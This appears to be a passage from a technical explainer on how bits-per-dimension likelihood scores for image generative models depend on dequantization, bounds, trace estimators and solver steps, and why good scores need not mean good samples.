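Bit depth can have an even larger effect. An 8-bit colour value consists of five leading bits, which give its approximate brightness, and three trailing bits for the fine gradations. The code length of an image is the length needed to encode the leading bits plus the length needed to encode the trailing bits once the leading ones are known. The score of a model trained on 5-bit images includes only the first part. If the trailing bits were pure noise, the 5-bit score would be 3 bits per dimension lower than the 8-bit score.

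Changing the colour space is harmless if every RGB colour maps to its own new colour, because the probability of the image stays the same. A conversion that rounds can merge several RGB colours into one. The model then needs fewer bits because it no longer has to distinguish them.

Some papers report log-likelihood in other units, which can be converted to bits per dimension. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) fitted models built from sums and products of simple distributions to 16 by 16 crops of ImageNet images. One of their best results was a log-likelihood of −2,455.89 nats per image. A colour crop of that size has 768 values, so this equals 2,455.89/(768 × ln 2), or about 4.61 bits per dimension. The converted score is still not comparable with scores for whole images, because a small crop gives the model less context for predicting each value.

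The number of test images also limits precision. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.58 bits per dimension across 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. The standard error of the average is therefore about 0.013 for those images, and would be about 0.006 for the full test set of 10,000. Much of this error cancels when two models are scored on the same images, but not when papers draw different subsets.

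### Augmented training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. The test images stay the same, so a score obtained with augmentation is still a code length for the same pixels, but it reflects both the model and the extra training data. Kingma and colleagues' diffusion model scored 2.65 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 2.49 with it. This 0.16 difference is larger than the gap between the first and last of the four diffusion models above.

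Esfandiari and colleagues list a score of 2.43 for a consistency trajectory model, which generates images in very few steps, and 2.62 for their own method. The consistency trajectory model used random flips in training, an extra GAN loss and a different kind of dequantization, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the 0.19 gap comes from better modelling.

### Scoring a noisier image

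Zheng and colleagues lowered one diffusion network's score by 0.14 bits per dimension with better dequantization noise, which tightened a valid bound. Scores are harder to compare when the noise is larger, because it can hide which integers the image contained.

The warm-start method of Shen and colleagues depends on this point. They add "warm-up" noise to an image before the diffusion process begins and use their own bound on the likelihood. They compare two noise levels. The smaller, which Kingma and colleagues used, has a standard deviation of about a sixth of the gap between adjacent colour values. The larger has a standard deviation of about 1.65 times that gap, so a noisy value of 128 could easily have started as 126 or 130.

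The two bounds respond to the larger noise in opposite ways on CIFAR-10:

| Bound | Smaller noise | Larger noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variational bound | 2.75 | 3.99 |
| Shen and colleagues' bound | 2.78 | 2.50 |

The standard bound rises at the larger noise level because recovering the integers from the noisy image takes many more bits, which outweighs the fall in diffusion loss. At the smaller level, the diffusion loss is 2.78 bits per dimension, and recovering the integers adds only 0.01. At the larger level, the diffusion loss falls to 1.27 because the network no longer has to model the finest detail, but recovering the integers adds 2.72. This is about as expected, since a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.65 colour levels has an entropy of about 2.77 bits.

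Shen and colleagues argue that the standard bound is too pessimistic here because it recovers each colour value from its own noisy version and ignores the neighbours, which would help narrow down the answer. The objection is fair, and the true score may be well below 3.99. However, recovering the integers still takes some bits. Their own bound at the larger noise level has two parts, 0.47 from the denoising errors and 2.04 for the fully noisy image. This breakdown includes neither the bits needed to recover the integers nor a correction for the scale of the pixel values, so it is unclear whether the total of 2.51 (reported elsewhere as 2.50) is a code length for the original image.

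The paper's compression experiment gives some support to the lower number. It reports an average of 2.57 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 using bits-back coding. But the code length in bits-back coding should match the standard variational bound, and the paper's values for that bound range from 2.69 to 3.99. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Whether Shen and colleagues' method holds a record depends on which bound is used. In a separate comparison of noise types, they report standard bounds for Gaussian noise of 2.69 on CIFAR-10 and 3.53 on the newer ImageNet-32. Kingma and colleagues' model does better on CIFAR-10, at 2.65, although it needed 10 million training steps compared with 300,000 for Shen and colleagues' model. The ImageNet-32 result only equals the flow matching score. The type of noise matters much less than the bound. With Shen and colleagues' own bound and noise of equal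 variance, scores ranged from 2.50 for Gaussian noise to 2.53 for uniform noise on CIFAR-10, and from 3.00 to 3.08 on ImageNet-32.

### Scoring a learned code

Many image generators work on a compressed code from an autoencoder instead of on pixels, and the density of such a code is not a pixel likelihood. Doubling every number in the code raises the negative log-density by exactly 1 bit per number, while the pictures stay the same. The code also usually leaves out some detail. To score the original pixels, an evaluator has to add the number of bits needed to reconstruct them exactly, then divide the total by the number of colour values in the image, not by the length of the code.

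### Errors from trace estimators

The ODE likelihood and the variational bound can be close. Esfandiari and colleagues got 3.72 with both methods for one model on the older ImageNet-32. But the ODE method adds its own numerical error, partly from estimating the trace.

Jagwani and colleagues compared two ways of estimating this trace for the same diffusion model. One was the Hutchinson estimator, with one or two random vectors. The other was their own method, StAD, which trains a small network to predict the trace. It starts from a result known as Stein's identity. If v is the velocity in the ODE, J its matrix of derivatives and s the score function of the noisy images, then

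E[tr J + v · s] = 0,

where E is the average over noisy images. The quantity −v · s therefore has the right average and is cheap to compute, since the diffusion model already provides both parts. It can still be wrong for an individual image, so the small network learns a correction δ by minimising

E[δ² + 2 v · ∇δ].

Integration by parts removes the derivatives of v from this loss, so training the correction never requires the trace itself.

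The comparison used uniform dequantization, matched solver settings and 2,048 test images per dataset:

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, one random vector | 3.403 | 3.783 |
| Hutchinson, two random vectors | 3.402 | 3.782 |
| StAD | 3.428 | 3.856 |

The two methods differ by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet-32, although the diffusion model is the same. These differences are as large as many claimed improvements. They probably reflect a bias in StAD, since using a second random vector barely changes the Hutchinson result. In a 26-dimensional test, where computing the exact trace was feasible, Jagwani and colleagues also found a slight bias in StAD.

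StAD was more than seven times faster than the Hutchinson estimator with one random vector. Its scores also varied less between images, with a standard deviation of 0.44 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.58, but this isn't necessarily an advantage. Adding a second random vector hardly changed the spread of the Hutchinson scores, so most of that spread must come from real differences between images, and StAD seems to smooth some of them out. The two methods still ranked images in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.98 on ImageNet-32.

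### Errors from too few solver steps

The solver approximates a continuous path with a finite number of steps, and using too few can make the score badly wrong. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* gives an extreme example, in which a flow matching model scored 3.12 on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 steps but appeared to score −9.93 with eight, −24.01 with four and −111.19 with one.

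A negative number of bits is impossible, so these results are obviously wrong. They probably arise because volume changes fastest close to the clean image. A solver with eight steps measures the rate there and applies it to an eighth of the path, which greatly exaggerates the total change. A smaller error of the same kind could produce a score that is too low but still plausible.

The paper addresses this by training a network to make long jumps along the path. Given an image and two times, the network predicts the average velocity and the average rate of volume change between them. For very short jumps, it learns from the velocity and estimated trace of an ordinary flow matching model. For longer jumps, one version of the method requires a single jump to agree with two jumps of half the length. The network can then generate an image and estimate its likelihood in a few steps.

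| Steps | CIFAR-10 (reference 3.12) | ImageNet-64 (reference 3.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

The reference scores come from the original model with 1,024 steps. With eight steps, the distilled network matches the reference on CIFAR-10 but differs from it by 0.17 on ImageNet-64. A lower score here means a larger error, so the paper correctly treats the result closest to the reference as the best. The network's one-step score of 1.62 on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects a larger error, though it would look like a record by a wide margin if compared with other models' scores.

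Both fast methods replace the calculated trace with a learned prediction. The resulting "density" may not add up to a total probability of 1, so there may be no code with the reported length, and prediction errors can make a model look better than it is. The approximate likelihoods may be acceptable when a user needs many of them, for example to compare images under one model, but they are weak evidence for a record won by a few hundredths of a bit.

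### Recent scores and their settings

The lowest recent scores come from evaluations that differ in several of these ways. The table includes two models from the comparison by Shen and colleagues: W-PCDM, a cascade of diffusion models from 2024, and Bayesian sample inference (BSI), from 2025. The entry for Esfandiari and colleagues is a combination of two diffusion models, one for high noise levels and one for low.

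| Dataset | Model | bpd | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | W-PCDM | 2.35 | Variational method |
| CIFAR-10 | Shen and colleagues | 2.50 | Own bound, larger starting noise, no augmentation; 2.69 with the standard bound |
| CIFAR-10 | Esfandiari and colleagues | 2.62 | ODE, truncated-normal dequantization |
| CIFAR-10 | BSI | 2.64 | Variational method |
| ImageNet-32, newer | Shen and colleagues | 3.01 | Own bound, larger starting noise, no augmentation; 3.53 with the standard bound |
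| ImageNet-32, newer | W-PCDM | 3.32 | Variational method |
| ImageNet-32, newer | BSI | 3.44 | Variational method |
| ImageNet-32, older | Esfandiari and colleagues | 3.72 | ODE, truncated-normal dequantization |
| ImageNet-64 | Shen and colleagues | 2.91 | Own bound, no augmentation |
| ImageNet-64 | W-PCDM | 2.95 | Variational method |

W-PCDM has the lowest CIFAR-10 score in the table, whichever bound Shen and colleagues use. Its score of 2.35 bits per dimension is close to its reported compression rate of 2.37. On the newer version of ImageNet-32, Shen and colleagues lead by 0.31 with their own bound but trail by 0.21 with the standard one. Their lead of 0.04 on ImageNet-64 also depends on using their own bound.

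### What to report with a score

A reader needs the following details to interpret a score:

- The dataset version, resolution, bit depth and any colour conversion, along with the number of test images and how the researchers chose them.
- Any data augmentation or additional training data.
- The object that received the score: integer pixels, pixels with dequantization noise, a noisier image or a learned code. For a continuous density, this includes the type and amount of noise and the correction for scaling.
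- Whether the number is exact, a bound or an approximation with no guarantee. For a bound, the reader also needs to know which one and how many samples the evaluator drew per image.
- For an ODE likelihood, the solver, its tolerance or number of steps, and the trace estimator. A second run with more steps shows whether the solver error is small enough to ignore.

A paper that introduces a new bound or estimator should also report the score from a standard method on the same trained model. Esfandiari and colleagues do this for their version of Kingma and colleagues' model. They report the ODE likelihood, which takes an average of 248 network evaluations to compute, and the variational bound, which readers can compare directly with the published one.

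## Why can a model with a good score produce poor samples, and the reverse?

A model can score better than another and still produce worse pictures, even when both scores come from the same test images and the same bound. Theis and colleagues demonstrated this with simple constructions, including a model that gets an excellent score but generates almost pure noise, and one that generates convincing photographs but gets a very poor score.

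### A good model hidden in noise

Take a good image model p and a useless one q, such as white noise. Build a third model that draws each picture from p with a probability of 1% and from q otherwise:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

About 99 of every hundred pictures from m are noise. Now score m on a photograph x. Since q(x) cannot be negative, m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x), and therefore

ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100.

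Adding the noise lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image. This equals 6.64 bits, or 0.0022 bits per dimension at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.0005 at 64 by 64. A score of 2.65 on CIFAR-10 would rise to at most 2.652, a smaller change than can occur when an evaluation is repeated. Theis and colleagues credit the argument to a 2015 workshop paper by van den Oord and Dambre, and add that the scores of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

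The penalty can be understood as code length. The sender first tells the receiver which component to use, then encodes the image with that component.Sending the choice of a component with a probability of 1% takes log₂ 100, or 6.64, bits. Sending the choice of the noise component would take only about 0.01 bits, but the sender never uses that component for test photographs.

This announcement takes the same number of bits for an image of any size, so its contribution to the score shrinks as D grows. The good component can also supply far less than 1% of the samples. If it supplies a fraction s of them, the penalty is log₂(1/s) bits per image.

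| Share of samples from the good model | Penalty in bits per image | bpd at 32 by 32 | bpd at 64 by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0016 |
| 1 in 1.8 billion | 30.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

Published CIFAR-10 scores often differ by only 0.01. A model could fall behind by that margin and produce one proper picture in 1.8 billion.

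### Convincing pictures with a dreadful score

A model that stores the training images in a table and outputs one at random produces good samples but gets a poor score. Every sample is a real photograph, but as with the k-means model, any other image has zero probability, so the score on new test images is infinite.

Theis and colleagues consider a slightly more general model, which adds a little Gaussian noise to each stored image xₙ:

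q(x) = (1/N) Σₙ N(x; xₙ, ε²I).

If ε is small enough, the noise is invisible and the samples still look perfect. The score is now finite but still very poor. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one colour level, and the closest stored image differs from a test photograph by 20 levels in a typical colour value. That value is then 20 standard deviations from the stored one, which gives a score of about 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for guessing uniformly at random. Widening the noise to 20 levels, the best choice for that distance, lowers the score to about 6.4 but makes the pictures visibly grainy.

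Looking at samples doesn't reliably expose this kind of memorisation. Researchers often print generated images next to their nearest neighbours in the training set to show that the model isn't copying. Theis and colleagues tested this check by cropping CIFAR-10 training images to 28 by 28 pixels and moving the crop diagonally, one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost the same, but in one example a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different training image the nearest neighbour, so a model that stores shifted copies would pass the check.

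Their third construction replaces the noise in the first mixture with the lookup table. The model now outputs a near-copy of a photograph 99% of the time and a sample from p otherwise. The same inequality applies, so the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats, which is 0.0022 bpd on CIFAR-10. If p generates poor pictures, the mixture therefore produces mostly realistic samples with almost the same score or a better one.

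The noise mixture and the memorising mixture therefore have almost the same score, although one produces static and the other copies training images. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, object to likelihood partly because it merges distinct failures into one number. They measure three qualities separately: whether samples look real, whether they cover the variety of the data, and whether they are new. To measure novelty, they treat any model as a mixture of new samples and noisy copies of training data, which is the form of the third construction. They found that some well-known models did well on realism and variety because the models had memorised real examples.

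### What an ideal observer could detect

The mixtures illustrate a general mismatch. Whether someone can tell a model's pictures from photographs depends on the total difference between two distributions over whole images, but bits per dimension divides that difference by D.

Imagine an observer who sees a single image, equally likely to be a photograph or a sample, and who knows both distributions exactly. The best strategy is to answer "photograph" whenever the true probability P(x) is greater than the model's Q(x). Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give the success rate of this strategy as

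½ + ½ TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical, in which case the observer can only guess, and 1 when they have no images in common. At a distance of 0.1, the observer is right 55% of the time.

An observer can add up small clues from every part of an image, whereas the score averages them. Suppose that real images consist of independent values, each bright half the time, and that a model makes each value bright 51% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003 bits per dimension, whatever the size of the image. An observer trying to tell real images from samples is right 50.5% of the time after seeing one value. Counting the bright values raises this to about 71% for an image with 3,072 values and about 87% for one with 12,288.

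How small must the KL divergence be to guarantee that the observer does badly? Pinsker's inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists among the standard relations between divergences, gives an answer:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)², so TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2).

For the observer to be right at most 55% of the time, the total variation must be at most 0.1. The inequality guarantees this if the KL divergence is at most 2 × 0.1², or 0.02 nats. Dividing by 3,072 × ln 2 gives about 0.00001 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Published scores usually have two decimal places, and a step of 0.01 is roughly a thousand times larger than that. Sampling error alone, about 0.006 for the full CIFAR-10 test set, is several hundred times larger.

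For larger divergences Pinsker's inequality becomes useless, because it allows a total variation above 1. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses another standard bound that still works there:

1 − TV(P, Q) ≥ ½ e^(−KL(P ‖ Q)).

The table applies whichever of the two bounds is tighter.

| KL divergence in nats | bpd above the floor, CIFAR-10 | An ideal observer is right at most |
|---|---|---|
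| 0.02 | 0.00001 | 55% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 75% |
| 4.61 | 0.0022 | 99.75% |
| 21.3 | 0.01 | virtually 100% |

Samples from the noise mixture are nearly as easy to distinguish from real images as its divergence allows. If the good component is the true distribution, an ideal observer can correctly tell whether an image is real or from the mixture 99.5% of the time. The maximum for any model with a divergence of 4.61 nats is 99.75%.

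The 0.02-nat threshold is sufficient but not necessary to limit the ideal observer to 55% accuracy, and it does not predict what human viewers will notice. For example, a model that never generates one tenth of real images, but is otherwise correct, has an infinite KL divergence. Its total variation is only 0.1, so the ideal observer is still limited to 55%.

People also detect far less than an ideal observer, who would notice a slight error in the statistics of invisible sensor noise. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator to separate its pictures from real ones. The discriminator was an ordinary network, yet its accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps. This happened even with the 25-epoch GAN, whose samples they considered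 remarkably good. So models far above the threshold may satisfy people. The calculation shows only that a score close to the best achievable one does not guarantee this.

### Missed images cost more than implausible ones

The KL divergence in the score runs from the data distribution P to the model distribution Q, and it treats missing real images very differently from generating unrealistic ones. Each image x contributes P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)). As Arjovsky and Bottou explain, this contribution grows without limit as the model's probability for a kind of real image approaches zero. An image that the model generates but that never occurs in reality contributes nothing, because P(x) is zero.

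Assigning probability to implausible images still worsens a model's score slightly, because total probability is 1 and less remains for real images. A model that assigns half its probability to implausible images can halve the probability of every real image, which adds only one bit per image.

An example in which half of all real pictures are sunsets and half are portraits shows the difference. One model produces both kinds, but half of its output is static. The other never produces static, but it almost never produces portraits either.

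| | Sunset | Portrait | Static | KL, data to model | KL, model to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Broad model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | infinite |
| Narrow model | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 3.98 bits | 0.99 bits |

Bits per dimension uses the data-to-model direction, and the broad model scores better by almost three bits, but someone judging pictures one at a time would choose the narrow model.

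The asymmetry matters when a model isn't flexible enough to match the data. The usual example is fitting one Gaussian to data with two separate peaks. If the peaks are at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, maximum likelihood gives a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 10. Its density is highest at 0, where there is practically no data. Minimising the divergence from model to data instead puts the Gaussian on one peak and leaves the other uncovered.

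Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, saw the same pattern in a small diffusion model trained on a branching two-dimensional shape. Many of its samples landed well outside the shape, which in an image model would correspond to broken pictures. They argue that training penalises the network heavily for leaving out rare kinds of data but gives it too few examples to learn them well. In their example, a weaker network learned a density that spread even further beyond the data. Diffusion training is closely related to maximum likelihood, though not identical to it.

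Their remedy, autoguidance, uses a weaker copy of the model. At each denoising step, the sampler compares the two models' predictions and moves further in the direction from the weak one to the strong one. The weak copy makes similar but larger errors, so this pulls samples back towards the data. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) gives the same diagnosis for VAEs and adapts another form of guidance to them. Guidance changes the distribution of samples, so a bpd score measured on the original model no longer describes it.

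Changing the model itself can also improve its samples. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained model and a frozen copy of it. Further training raises the model's likelihood relative to the copy on real images and lowers it on images that the copy generated. Using these generated images adds an explicit penalty for the model's own implausible output, which maximum likelihood lacks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the FID of a strong diffusion model from 1.79 to 1.30 with the same architecture, so the network was capable of better pictures than its original training had produced. This is indirect evidence about likelihood, because such diffusion models train on a reweighted version of the variational bound.

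### Huszár's case for the opposite direction

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) argues that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who only wants realistic samples. It starts with a problem in autoregressive models of text. During training and likelihood evaluation, the model predicts each symbol from the real symbols before it, but during generation it predicts from its own output. One unlikely symbol can create a context that never occurred in training, after which the output degenerates.

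Researchers had tried to fix this by sometimes feeding the model its own symbols during training, a technique called scheduled sampling. Huszár showed that the technique has the wrong optimum. In the extreme case, with sequences of two symbols, the best model under that objective treats the second symbol as independent of the first. He concluded that the likelihood objective itself was the problem.

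His alternative starts from a person who looks at samples and judges whether they are natural. Huszár assumes that the perceived quality of an image depends on its surprisal, −log P(x), for an observer who has learned the true distribution P. A model Q should then minimise the average surprisal of its own samples, −E[log P(x)] with x drawn from Q. On its own, this would reward a model that always outputs the single most probable image. To keep the samples varied, he subtracts the entropy of Q, and the result is

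−E[log P(x)] + E[log Q(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P),

the divergence from model to data. It heavily penalises samples that would be improbable in reality and tolerates missing varieties. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both directions have the same optimum. They differ in which errors an imperfect model makes.

Huszár did not propose this divergence as a practical training objective. It requires P(x) for each generated image, and researchers have only a finite set of photographs. He suggested a family of divergences between the two extremes:

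JS_π(P ‖ Q) = π KL(P ‖ M) + (1 − π) KL(Q ‖ M), with M = πP + (1 − π)Q.

When π is close to 0, minimising this divergence behaves like maximum likelihood, and when π is close to 1, it behaves like minimising the reverse KL divergence. At π = ½ it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN objective approximates. He offered this to explain why GAN samples looked better than those of likelihood-trained models.

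Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replied that the argument assumes unlimited data. If P is the set of training images, KL(Q ‖ P) is finite only if Q gives zero probability to every other image, so the optimal model can only copy training images. Huszár had acknowledged the same problem, so the reply is a stronger objection to training with this divergence than to his account of perception. But it does show why a measure that penalizes omissions is valuable. A model can easily produce good samples by generating only a few kinds of picture, and such a measure penalizes it for leaving out the rest.

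The direction of the divergence doesn't fully explain the difference between GANs and VAEs either. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, GANs trained to minimise the data-to-model divergence still produced sharp samples from only a few modes, or clusters of similar images. GANs also drop more modes than their limited capacity would force them to. The tutorial suggests that the type of network and the approximations made in training may matter more. Architecture may also contribute to the opposite problem, good coverage with poor samples. Li and Malik's method ensures that every training image has a generated image nearby, but it long lagged behind in sample quality. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026), which builds on this method, traces part of the deficit to the network that turns noise into images.

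Neither direction of the KL divergence measures how similar two images are. Arjovsky and Bottou consider continuous distributions concentrated on thin surfaces in the space of images. If the model's surface is slightly misaligned with the real one, both KL divergences are generally infinite, however close together the surfaces are, even though the samples could look excellent. Blau and Michaeli leave open which divergence best matches human perception.

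Recent work still treats realism and coverage as separate goals, though they need not conflict. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) reports that, with its training method, stronger guidance improves image quality while largely preserving coverage, and sometimes improves both.

### Three replies

A perfect likelihood score does imply perfect samples, as Theis and colleagues accept. The KL divergence is then zero, so no observer can tell the model's samples from real images better than chance. Pinsker's inequality extends this guarantee to models that are almost perfect, but they must be within hundredths of a nat per image of the best possible score, which is unknown. If the best possible score for CIFAR-10 were 2.4 bits per dimension, a model that scored 2.50 would still be 213 nats per image away.

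Another reply is that nobody trains a model to produce noise 99% of the time. Maximum likelihood training would remove the noise almost at once. Expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit the weights of a mixture, resets each weight to that component's average share of the probability of the data. Encoding a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 16,435 more bits under uniform noise than under a model that scores 2.65 bits per dimension. The noise's share is therefore about 99 × 2^(−16,435), and a single update reduces its weight from 0.99 to practically zero.

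In the memorising mixture, by contrast, the lookup table fits the training images better than p does. With noise of one colour level, the table encodes them at about 1.4 bits per dimension. Further training on those images would increase the table's weight in the mixture, and only testing on held-out images would reveal the memorisation.

The constructions prove that a model can have a good score and poor samples, or the reverse, but they don't show how often this happens in trained models. Li and Malik argue that score and sample quality should improve together among models that cannot drop modes, because a model that must cover all the data can improve its samples only by fitting the data better. They think this may explain why researchers once judged generative models by sample quality, since most of those models maximised likelihood. Sample quality became an unreliable measure with GANs,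 which can drop modes. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which models of small image patches with better likelihoods also produced samples that were better at fooling people, but all of those models had been trained to maximise likelihood. They warn that the correlation might disappear for models with other objectives.

The third reply defends the score by looking at what else a model can do. Theis and colleagues point out that the noise mixture would still work well for inpainting (filling in missing pixels), denoising and classification. Let y be the missing pixels or a class label, and x the image or the visible part of it. Given x, the mixture predicts

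α p(y|x) + (1 − α) q(y|x), with α = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99),

where σ is the logistic function. The weight α is the probability that x came from the good component. Before seeing any image it is 0.01. For a complete CIFAR-10 photograph, with the scores used above, ln p(x) exceeds ln q(x) by about 11,400 nats, and ln 99 is only 4.6, so α is 1 to thousands of decimal places. With half of the picture missing, the visible half still favours p by several thousand nats. The mixture therefore fills in the rest as well as p would, even though 99% of the pictures it generates from scratch are static.

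The almost unchanged score is appropriate for these tasks, because the mixture contains all the knowledge in p and a real image is enough to select it. Generation starts without a real image, so the component weights alone determine whether a sample comes from p or from the noise. With the 99% mixture, a user could discard the noise and get one good picture in about a hundred draws. This would be impractical if only one draw in 1.8 billion gave a good picture, yet the score would be only 0.01 bits per dimension worse.

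## Which parts of an image does the score count?

Bits per dimension gives equal weight to every bit a model needs to encode an image. A bit that distinguishes a dog from a truck counts as much as one that distinguishes a blue value of 200 from 201 in a patch of sky. Very few of the bits concern the object. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so naming the class takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits per image, which is about 0.001 bits per dimension. The class affects many pixels, but knowing it in advance would save even a perfect model no more than 3.3 bits on average. The last binary digits of the image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 3,072 bits, or one bit per dimension.

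### High-order and low-order bits

In binary, the colour value 181 is 10110101. Its five leading or high-order digits, 10110, stand for 22, its three trailing or low-order digits, 101, stand for 5, and 8 × 22 + 5 = 181. With h for the leading digits of all the colour values in an image x, and l for the trailing digits, the code length is

−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ Q(h) − log₂ Q(l|h).

Menick and Kalchbrenner (2018), in *Generating High Fidelity Images with Subscale Pixel Networks and Multidimensional Upscaling*, measured a split of this kind. They trained one autoregressive network on the three leading bits of every colour value and another to fill in the other five. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the leading bits took 0.63 bits per dimension and the rest 2.90, for a total of 3.53. They also trained a model on 5-bit versions of the images, and it scored 1.41. Subtraction gives the approximate cost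 of three groups of bits (approximate because the scores come from different networks):

| Part of each colour value | Raw bits | Bits needed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading bits | 3 | 0.63 |
| Next two bits | 2 | 0.78 |
| Three trailing bits | 3 | 2.12 |
| Whole value | 8 | 3.53 |

The model compresses the leading bits to about a fifth of their raw size, but the trailing bits only to about 70%. So 60% of the score comes from the trailing bits, which can change a colour value by at most 7 levels out of 255. The leading bits' share of the score falls as images get larger, from 18% at 64 by 64 pixels to 15% at 128 by 128 and 13% at 256 by 256.

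Sensor noise probably accounts for much of what the trailing bits add to the score, and that part cancels when we compare two scores. But the trailing bits also contain regularities that a model can learn, and learning them lowers the score just as much as learning the shape of a dog.

Suppose, for example, that software adjusted the contrast of a set of photographs, and that rounding then left 68.4% of the colour values even. Model A treats the last bit of each value as a coin toss, which costs 1 bit. Model B is identical except that it has learned the imbalance, so the last bit costs it an average of

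−0.684 log₂ 0.684 − 0.316 log₂ 0.316 = 0.90 bits.

Model B's score is 0.1 bits per dimension better than Model A's, which is ten times the margin between many published CIFAR-10 scores. Their pictures differ only in whether a value is, say, 180 or 181, a difference nobody could see. To gain the same 0.1 from the three most significant bits on ImageNet-64, a model would have to reduce those bits' total contribution to the score by about a sixth.

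### Training on 5-bit images

One response is to delete the trailing bits before training. In *Glow*, Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) did this with a normalizing flow that generated celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels. They kept five bits per colour value, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256, and wrote that this improved visual quality but made colours slightly less faithful. Without the trailing bits, a network can use more of its limited capacity for the shape of a face.

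They also reported scores at both bit depths for three datasets:

| Dataset | 8-bit | 5-bit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.35 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| ImageNet-32 | 4.09 | 1.99 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet-64 | 3.81 | 1.76 | 2.05 |

The three trailing bits therefore account for about half of each 8-bit score, but the difference between two models' scores can still come mostly from the five leading bits. On ImageNet-64, Menick and Kalchbrenner's model beats Glow by 0.28 bits per dimension with 8-bit images and by 0.35 with 5-bit images, so its entire advantage seems to lie in the leading bits. Part of the gap may come from slack in Glow's bound, since Glow adds uniform noise to the pixel values.

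### Rate and distortion in a diffusion model

Dividing colour values into digits is a crude way to separate what people can see from what they can't. Diffusion models allow a finer separation because they build an image gradually, from high noise to low. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses this gradual process to work out how many bits go to each level of detail.

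Their process adds Gaussian noise to an image x in 1,000 steps, which gives increasingly noisy versions x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀. With r for the noising process and q for the model, the variational bound on the code length is

KL(r(x₁₀₀₀|x) ‖ q(x₁₀₀₀)) + Σ KL(r(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, x) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁|xₜ)) − log Q(x|x₁),

where the sum runs from t = 2 to t = 1,000. We can read this as a message in instalments. The sender first transmits x₁₀₀₀, which costs about 0.00001 bits per dimension because almost nothing of the image is left in it. The sender then transmits x₉₉₉, x₉₉₈ and so on. The receiver already has xₜ and can compute the model's prediction for the next version, so each instalment costs only the KL divergence between that prediction and the distribution the sender draws from. The final term pays for the exact integers once the receiver has x₁.

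At any stage, the receiver can estimate the finished picture. A noisy version is a mixture xₜ = √ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, where ε is the noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Subtracting the noise that the network predicts, ε̂(xₜ), and rescaling gives

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂(xₜ)) / √ᾱₜ.

The rate is the number of bits received so far, and the distortion is the root-mean-square difference between x̂ and x, in colour levels. The table gives both for the model with the best samples on CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues trained this model on a reweighted version of the bound.

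| Stage of the message | Bits per dimension so far | Bytes per image so far | Error in colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.000 | 0 | 67.6 |
| 500 steps | 0.007 | 3 | 38.0 |
| 800 steps | 0.054 | 21 | 18.5 |
| 900 steps | 0.120 | 46 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.776 | 682 | 0.95 |
| Exact integers | 3.75 | 1,440 | 0 |

After 900 steps the receiver has 3% of the message and a picture with a typical error of 12 levels out of 255. The last 100 steps reduce the error to 0.95 levels and bring the rate to 1.78 bits per dimension. The other 1.97 bits, more than half of the total, only correct the remaining error, which Ho and colleagues describe as imperceptible. We would expect about this many bits, because specifying a Gaussian error of that size to the nearest whole level takes roughly 2 bits.

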